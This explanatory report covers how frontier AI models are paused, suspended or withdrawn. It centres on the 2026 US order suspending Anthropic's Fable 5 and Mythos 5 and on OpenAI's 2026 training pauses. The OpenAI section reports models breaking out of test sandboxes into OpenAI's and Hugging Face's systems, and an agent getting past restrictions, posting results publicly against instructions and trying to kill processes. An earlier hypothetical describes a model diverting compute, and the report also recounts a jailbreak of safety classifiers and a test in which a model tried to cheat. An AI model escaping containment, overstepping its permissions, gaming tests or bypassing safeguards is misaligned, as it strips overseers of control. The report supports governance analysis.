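# Pausing frontier AI systems and withdrawing them for good: how the two differ and how each is governed

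## What can be paused, withdrawn or deleted

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer trains it by having computers in a data centre adjust a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. More training follows, often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the software adjusts the weights according to how its attempts score. The finished weights are a file. Anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model to produce output, which engineers call inference.

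Developers and governments have stopped frontier AI models for hours, for weeks and permanently, and the words "pause", "ban" and "shutdown" do not specify what has stopped. For example, at the end of November 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, set out several voluntary safety measures at once in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported a delay to one model, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* led with a halt to releases. These were two different measures, and Anthropic had taken both.

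### Five things a stop can act on

A stop can apply to a training run, the developer's own use of a model, outsiders' access to it, its weights, or the computers involved.

A developer can pause training. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research projects inside the company continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Such a pause leaves existing models unchanged, which is part of its appeal but also limits what it can achieve. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training (the refinement of a model after pretraining). They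 argue that if dangerous models already exist, stopping new training runs matters less and governance has to turn to inference.

Developers also use their models internally before anyone else can, including for research on the next model. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and introduced a 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model may help improve its successors. The aim is to slow "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The waiting period restricts only how a model is used, so one that Anthropic has found safe for internal use may still do security and safety research during the 14 days, according to Mynavi News. Amodei wants legislation to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

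When most people say a model has gone offline, they mean that outside access to it has ended. Suspending access can break things because customers already use the model and may have built products on it. A halt to release, such as Anthropic's, doesn't carry this risk, since it withholds a new model from people who have never had it.

The weights matter separately because a developer can end all access to a model and still have the weights file. If someone steals a copy, the developer can also lose control of the weights while access to the model continues. Partly because of this risk, Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access.

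Large models mostly run in data centres that belong to cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which can cut a model off whether or not its developer agrees. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) distinguishes an AI company's power to revoke access to a model from a compute provider's power to take away the hardware that the model would need to spread by itself. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers keep a direct line to their cloud operator, so that the operator can physically shut down the machines on request. This is less precise than what a developer can do, because a data centre operator can usually only turn off the whole model, while a developer can disable a single feature.

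### Access through servers and possession of the weights

Most business customers reach a frontier model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests from the customer's software to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The model's weights stay on those servers, so the developer can slow a customer's access, move everyone to an older version or end the service without anyone else's cooperation.

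A developer loses all of these options once someone else has a copy of the model's weights. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off those copies. A leak has the same effect as a release. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* warns that in either case the developer can no longer decommission the systems that other people build on those weights.

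In an intermediate case, a developer gives a copy of the weights to a partner that hosts the model or builds it into a product. The developer can then order a stop, but the partner has to carry it out. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the company that trains a model is often not the one that serves it to users, so a rule addressed only to developers may miss the company able to shut the model down. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing models at the stage of use and found that commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. That rating assumes a cooperative host and users of low to medium capability. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a host with the resources of a state.

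How hard it is to shut down escaped copies of an AI system depends on where they run. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to switch off a rogue system that stays inside data centres, once someone has located it. They are unsure whether it is technically possible to shut down a system that has spread across personal computers, and the approaches they list for further research include turning off parts of the electrical grid.

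### Deployment corrections

A developer that does control access to its model has many options short of shutting it down. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) give the fullest list in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. They define a deployment correction as a step that a developer takes when a model already in service proves dangerous. They argue that testing before release will miss some dangers, and that others appear only later, when users find ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to outside tools.

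The mildest corrections limit who may use the model. A developer can block particular people or places, as OpenAI did with users in Italy, or admit only approved users. If the developer prepares the approved list in advance, emergency services and energy companies can keep using the model when everyone else loses access.

Limits on request frequency cap how much anyone can do with the model. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises the number of requests customers can send per hour, which makes automated agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover such agents running a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old cap for all but its safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

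A developer can also limit a model's capabilities. It might filter out answers that contain malware or the genetic sequence of a virus, reduce the amount of text the model can take in at once, or stop letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further for their own tasks). According to a footnote in the paper, training a model to refuse steers it away from dangerous output but does not remove the underlying capability.

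A developer can limit use cases by forbidding certain applications, such as self-driving cars, or by cutting the model off from tools such as a web browser. To enforce a ban on an application, the developer must check customers' identities so that it knows who is doing what.

In the taxonomy, shutdown covers four measures: taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, decommissioning it (which can include destroying the data), and forbidding its return until it passes an independent review. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic output. Meta withdrew Galactica, its language model for science, after three days in 2022 because it invented facts. These were easy cases, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, because hardly anyone depended on either system.

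The paper presents these as measures a developer can combine, and it borrows from cybersecurity a four-stage process for using them. In the preparation stage, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, decides who has the authority to act and agrees on fallbacks with customers. One sample threshold is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then hold an emergency meeting and restrict the model to safety-critical users, moving everyone else back to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. In the monitoring stage, staff watch logs, test results and outside reports, and sort real alarms from false ones. In the execution stage, the developer alerts the authorities, contains the damage and then addresses the root cause. In the recovery stage, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outsiders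 involved, before returning it to use. For a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, the paper calls for an "extremely high bar" for its return and suggests decommissioning if no fix is good enough.

Another of their invented cases shows how quickly a partial cutoff can lead to a full shutdown and then to withdrawal. Shortly after 1 a.m., about 15 per cent of a model's answers stop having anything to do with the questions. Complaints pass a preset limit of 3 per cent, and the system automatically cuts off all but a small group of essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has established that customers' requests are being hijacked. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows the playbook and orders a full shutdown. Tests later show that a copy of the model was responsible. A user had asked it to develop an antiviral drug, and it was diverting other copies' computing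 power to the task. The company then withdraws the model and cancels its planned fine-tuning. When the system first cut users off, nobody could have known whether the stop would be temporary or permanent.

These cases are fictional, and there is little evidence that developers have prepared to this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that mentions many of the measures, from rolling back to an earlier version to deleting the model as a last resort, but criticises it for not specifying what would trigger a pause. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for standard playbooks on when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke API access or roll a model back. Incentives are part of the problem, because a developer that shuts a model down may lose customers to a less careful rival, and a contract that guarantees uptime can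 push it to bring the model back too early. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend writing exceptions into such contracts beforehand.

### From suspension to deletion

The taxonomy puts market removal and decommissioning under the same heading. That makes sense in an emergency, because either measure ends the service, but the two differ greatly in whether the model can come back. The taxonomy also has no category for retirement, in which a developer ends service for an older model even if nothing has gone wrong.

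| Term | What happens | What a return takes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A developer halts training, testing or internal use and means to resume | A decision to resume |
| Restriction | The model keeps running, with limits on who may use it, for what or how much | Lifting the limits |
| Suspension | Users lose access for a time to a model already in use | Restoring access |
| Withdrawal | Users lose access and nobody plans a return | A change of plan, and surviving weights |
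| Recall | A supplier gets copies or installations out of use | Supplying them again |
| Retirement | A developer ends service for an older model as planned | Stored weights and computers to run them |
| Decommissioning | A developer or host dismantles what the model needs to run, up to deleting the weights | Rebuilding; after deletion, another copy of the weights or a new training run |

EU law has its own definitions of withdrawal and recall, and its "withdrawal" is narrower than the one in the table.

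A pause or suspension also needs a restart condition, which is what someone must show before the activity may resume. These conditions vary considerably in strength. In the moratorium that O'Brien and colleagues describe, an independent reviewer must approve the model's return. Anthropic's delay ends when the company itself is satisfied. Johnson reported that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

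### Three kinds of reversibility

A stop can be reversible in three senses. It is legally reversible if someone is permitted to undo it, technically reversible if the weights, the computers and the staff to run them still exist, and practically reversible if undoing it restores what was there before.

Suppose that a developer switches off a model for three weeks and keeps the weights. The model has 900 business customers at the start, and by the time it returns 300 of them have moved to a rival. (All of these figures are invented.)

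The stop is fully reversible legally because the developer acted on its own initiative, no court or regulator has forbidden the model, and the contracts allow service to resume. If a regulator had ordered the shutdown, the decision to end it might have been the regulator's, and the developer could have had to wait even if it was ready on the second day.

Technically it is reversible too. Engineers load the same weights onto the same kind of machines, and the model works as it did before.

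In practice it is only partly reversible. The 300 customers have rewritten their software for the rival's model, tested it and perhaps signed a one-year contract. Some may come back, but restoring the model does not ensure that they will. A stop probably becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts and the more products customers have built on the model. Tay had been online for only 16 hours when it was stopped, so people had built almost nothing that depended on it.

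Suppose the developer instead deletes every copy of the weights on the last day. The law still permits the system's return, but the developer can't restore it, even if all 900 customers are waiting. It would have to train a new model, which would not be the same one.

A stop is temporary if whoever ordered it means it to end, and reversible if it can in fact be undone. A stop can be one without being the other. The three-week suspension was temporary from its first day, but the developer still lost a third of its customers because of it. Conversely, a developer may end service for an old model with no thought of bringing it back, but keep the weights in storage. Everyone regards that withdrawal as permanent, yet the model could be running again as soon as somebody found the computers for it.

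## The US order that suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models were suspended much as in the hypothetical three-week case. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. Throughout the suspension, the company still had the weights and the computers to run the models and lacked only permission.

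### Launch and shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Only members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure or ask about sensitive biology. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

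Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbade the company to give either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, as Fortune (2026) reported that night, Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers, said it would comply and called the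 matter a misunderstanding. Its other models stayed available.

### An export licence for using a model

Export control law is meant to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign adversaries. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department administers it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. BIS can tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The letter takes effect at once. BIS doesn't have to publish a draft rule and collect comments first, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export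 Controls Directive"* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence in a country of concern. Lutnick mentioned China and Russia, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain how military intelligence there would use the models, or what evidence he had.

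The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Suppose a Canadian engineer at a company in Ohio puts a question to Fable 5, and the computers that answer her are in Virginia. The order covers her even though nothing has left the country, provided that an answer from Fable 5 counts as a release of technology.

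Most of the legal doubt concerns that proviso. A person who receives a model's weights receives the technology itself, but an API customer receives only answers. BIS had stated in three advisory opinions (2009, 2011 and 2014) that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests it did not think BIS already had that power.

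Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers possible government replies. One relies on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to Claude. If distillation can copy a model's abilities, access to the model might amount to release. But the same regulations exempt object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from the deemed-export rule, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code that programmers write. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

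Rozenshtein has raised another theory, which treats the models' answers as the technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which can include software for cyberattacks. This theory avoids the problem of release, since a user clearly receives the answer. However, Lutnick's letter was directed at the two models, not any class of answers.

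Neither theory accounts for the order's breadth. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The order looks fairly solid as a control on the weights and on foreign employees who handle them directly, but weak as a control on hundreds of millions of ordinary users.

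### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address only shows roughly where a user is, so blocking foreign addresses would still have left every foreign national in the United States with access, and each of them would have been a possible violation.

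Business accounts made this harder, since one account may serve employees of a dozen nationalities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls to establish the nationality of people using their AI systems, though few companies could set up such controls over a weekend.

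The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers that an inspector can trace. This is a good objection for software that people can copy, but it fits Fable 5 less well, because every request had to pass through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and Anthropic could close them all within hours. The servers gave the government an effective chokepoint, but it had no way to let only Americans through.

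### The disputed way around the safeguards

The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had behaved. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said officials had asked the company to fix the problem or pull the model, and it had refused. He said the jailbreak was enough to make a cyber weapon operable. A senior official complained of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied that the government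 had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it.

These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, since a company that considered the finding trivial would have had an obvious reason to refuse. *Fable 6*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, dates the request, the refusal and the order all to 12 June, which would mean Anthropic had less than a day to change its mind.

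Anthropic's argument that the finding was minor depends on how its filters work. Much of Fable 5's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that seem dangerous. Anthropic deliberately made them overcautious, so they also block a wide margin of probably harmless requests around the dangerous ones. A weak jailbreak unlocks only requests in this margin. A more serious one unlocks a particular harmful task, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic says Amazon's technique unlocked only requests in the margin.

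Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Based on these results, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large stake in the outcome. The tests also address a narrower question than the one officials may have had in mind. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. Someone who has seen one bypass succeed might reasonably wonder how far the next will go. Anthropic could answer that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though it conceded that somebody probably would eventually.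 It added that a government that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would have to stop nearly every new model from every company. This seems to me the stronger argument, since Commerce took no action against the rival systems.

In July a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, what the order was based on. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it was based on an evaluation of the risks and denied that it was based on a phone call, after reports that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. When members pressed him on who had made the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless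 CAISI changed its view or Kessler meant a different assessment.

### Eighteen days of talks

Anthropic sent people to Washington and negotiated with the government daily, while others put pressure on Commerce. More than 80 security executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The European Commission warned that the controls should not discriminate.

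On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose customer that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that Fable 5's answers are the kind of informational material that Congress has shielded from some trade restrictions. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted.

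The US first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, Lutnick told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, listed in an annex. About 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nobody had to screen users by nationality.

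Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards. That sequence seems reasonable because restricting access to a list of known organisations limits who can misuse a model even if its filters fail, whereas Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its filters.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him referring to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", which implies that the risks had changed since 12 June. One change was Anthropic's new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

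The company had also made promises. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, it agreed to look for security risks and address them, to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- Government evaluators get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release.
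- Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks quickly, notifies the government and shares the new safeguards for independent testing.
- Anthropic sets up teams for joint research and gives the government computing power for tests.
- Anthropic works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

According to its own description, the list includes both work already under way and new proposals, so it is unclear how much of it the government obtained through the order. The new classifier is the clearest concession, but Anthropic could have trained it while Fable 5 stayed online.

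### What came back, and what the suspension cost

| Who | Model | Return |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 US organisations on Commerce's list | Mythos 5 | Approval on 26 June |
| Users of Claude.ai, the Claude Platform, Claude Code and Claude Cowork | Fable 5 | From 1 July, worldwide |
| Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms | Fable 5 | "As quickly as possible" after 30 June, with no date |
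| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5 | Still under discussion with the government on 30 June |

Anthropic could restore Fable 5 on its own services within a day of getting permission, so the suspension was almost fully reversible technically. The legal reversal was complete, since neither model needed a licence any more. But access to Mythos 5 stayed narrower than the law allowed, because Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which partners should have it.

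Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which makes the model slightly worse for some users. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says it will try to reduce these false flags.

While they waited, customers could use Anthropic's other models or switch to a rival's. Legion said that neither its platform nor its business could easily do without Fable 5, and that each day without the model made the company less able to survive, according to TechSpot. As a plaintiff, Legion had reason to emphasise the harm. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which probably limited the damage, as it did with Microsoft's Tay. If Anthropic is right that no other model is as good at finding security vulnerabilities as Mythos 5, organisations that used it to check their own systems had no equivalent. Axios' *Commerce Department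 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of US allies.

Anthropic's announcement of the return does not include figures for lost revenue or lost customers. The timing was at least awkward, because the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on 1 June.

### No criteria and no end date

Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", to last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it. Anthropic could apply for a licence through BIS's online portal. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter like the one Commerce sent does not need their formal sign-off. Accounts of the letter do not mention a way to appeal.

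Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask which criteria would lead Commerce to rescind the requirement, on what timeline, and who in the administration would decide (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the export statute sets for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

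Lifting the order didn't settle these questions. Lutnick's letters refer to progress, safeguards and commitments, but contain no threshold that another developer could measure its own model against. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* made this complaint after the partial return, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. A private letter is very fast, which matters if officials believe that a dangerous capability is loose. That explains why Commerce skipped a hearing on 12 June, but not why it didn't publish its reasons in the eighteen days it had to do so.

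Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, though under a statute with a transparent process.

### OpenAI's next release

On 26 June, the day of the partial return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had previewed the model's capabilities to officials, who asked for the limited release. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" and expected broader availability within weeks.

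Ten days before the order on Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation of this kind, under which developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before its release. OpenAI cited that framework when explaining its decision, so the staged release might have happened anyway. The treatment of Anthropic must still have made the request harder to refuse. Kessler said much the same in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next laboratory come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

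## OpenAI's training pauses of July to October 2026

OpenAI chose to pause parts of its research at least six times in 2026 and decided when to resume, whereas Anthropic stopped because the Commerce Department ordered it to. OpenAI's pauses applied to training, testing and internal use, so customers did not lose a model they already had.

OpenAI made several overlapping stops, with different triggers and end dates, and one was permanent. Press coverage tended to merge them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, counted two training pauses by late September.

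| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Restart condition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of one long-horizon model | Unwanted behaviour during limited use by staff | Unpublished; over several weeks before 20 July | New safeguards, tested on replays of earlier failures | OpenAI |
| Frontier models running code or internet-capable tools in research clusters | Hugging Face incident | From 20 July; the end differed by workload | Each workload meets new security controls | OpenAI |
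| RL training of the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Hardened training environments and wider monitoring | OpenAI |
| The largest planned RL run | Hugging Face incident and signs of Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | New security requirements and more evidence of good behaviour | OpenAI |
| Work on the Astra model below a new security standard | Finding that Astra might have critical hacking ability | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Move to an environment that meets the standard | OpenAI |
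| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | Incident of 20 September | 11 days, to 1 October | Gap closed and further attack tests done | OpenAI |
| Training of the model in the September incident | Same incident | Permanent | None | OpenAI |

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI disclosed the earliest of these pauses on 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company had built a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods. In the spring it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and it then allowed limited internal use under monitoring. Earlier models tended to give up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got past it. In one test, the user told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat,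 but it posted them to a public code repository. OpenAI paused access after several such incidents.

Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

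OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. One of these was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, so the low rating seems partly due to luck. Replays are also weak evidence in general, as OpenAI concedes in a footnote, because a model doesn't always do the same thing twice.

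Limited access had resumed several weeks before the post appeared, and OpenAI did not say when the halt began or ended. Unlike the halt, the public submission was not easy to undo. OpenAI quickly closed it, but other people working on the same benchmark had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

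OpenAI had interrupted the same tests two weeks earlier. At the start of July, its agents (models that act through tools over many steps) caused an outage in an internal service. Staff removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. As early as late May, a different team had seen an agent communicating in ways it shouldn't, and cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand what this meant. They had repaired the faults they knew about. If such repairs are the only condition for restarting, a system will be restarted even when nobody yet understands its real problem.

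The stop on 20 July went much further. OpenAI halted inference by frontier models in its research clusters wherever a model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. This also interrupted much training, because RL depends on a model's attempts at tasks, and many of those attempts involve running code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company shut down the container service used for training, which provides the isolated spaces where a model's code runs. OpenAI brought the service back with heavy restrictions, and the computing power used for RL fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit them.

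OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the activity. It has not deleted them, but it gave no condition for lifting the quarantine.

### Two weeks without RL, and a longer wait for the largest run

OpenAI disclosed the best-known pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped RL training for two weeks on its "latest models intended for deployment". The company gave no dates, but later said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that it fell in late July and early August and ended before OpenAI disclosed it.

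The pause was also limited to some aspects of training, and other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). RL on Astra, the company's next flagship, did not stop completely. OpenAI said that between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in Astra-class RL experiments went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures, so some may have gone to other runs.

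OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. But OpenAI formed this view of Astra only on the night of 6 August. If the two-week pause began soon after 20 July, Astra's abilities can't have prompted it. They better explain what stayed on hold afterwards.

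The most important of these was the largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra. OpenAI delayed it while running smaller training jobs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend and accepts their oversight. The run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it started on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

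It is unclear whether this run had begun before the hold. In August OpenAI called it "planned", but in September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had "previously paused". The hold either postponed the run, like Anthropic's later delay to pretraining, or interrupted training already under way.

OpenAI didn't publish a threshold for how much evidence of alignment would be enough. *Path to Astra* reports some results, but they support Astra's release more directly than they support the new run. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, in a simulated environment where the testers had planted targets that a model could attack to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is a large improvement and a sensible thing to measure, but the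 result covers one trained model in a test that its own developer designed. It is weaker evidence of what a future version might do halfway through training.

### Where the computing power went

On 7 August, OpenAI announced another pause in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), this time of any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. By 18 August it had moved some of this work to environments that met those controls, but "a significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting.

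OpenAI measured how this stop affected its use of GPUs (the chips used to train and run models). In the week after 7 August, the number assigned to Astra-class RL fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other classes of model rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had occupied roughly a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers switched to other models while Astra was off limits, and says colleagues' accounts support this.

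The July stop shut down the container service for every model that needed it, so total RL computing fell. The August stop applied to only one class of model, and the chips were moved to other work. The August stop may still have achieved its purpose, which was to keep a possibly dangerous model out of weakly secured environments. But a pause that names a single model may not slow AI development as a whole. OpenAI draws much the same lesson, and suggests that debates about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the computing power that new controls free up.

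Anthropic's pause, announced on 31 August, instead covered its higher-risk RL environments, which are the tasks, tools and simulated settings in which a model trains. A pause of this kind applies whichever model is training, so if an environment lets agents attack computer systems, for example, researchers can't get round the pause by putting a different model into it. They can still move the chips to safer environments, so this approach, like OpenAI's August stop, would not necessarily reduce total training.

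### How work resumed after July

OpenAI lifted the July halt in stages. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move to the new environments. That order makes sense if the restart depends on evidence about how models behave, since getting that evidence requires experiments.

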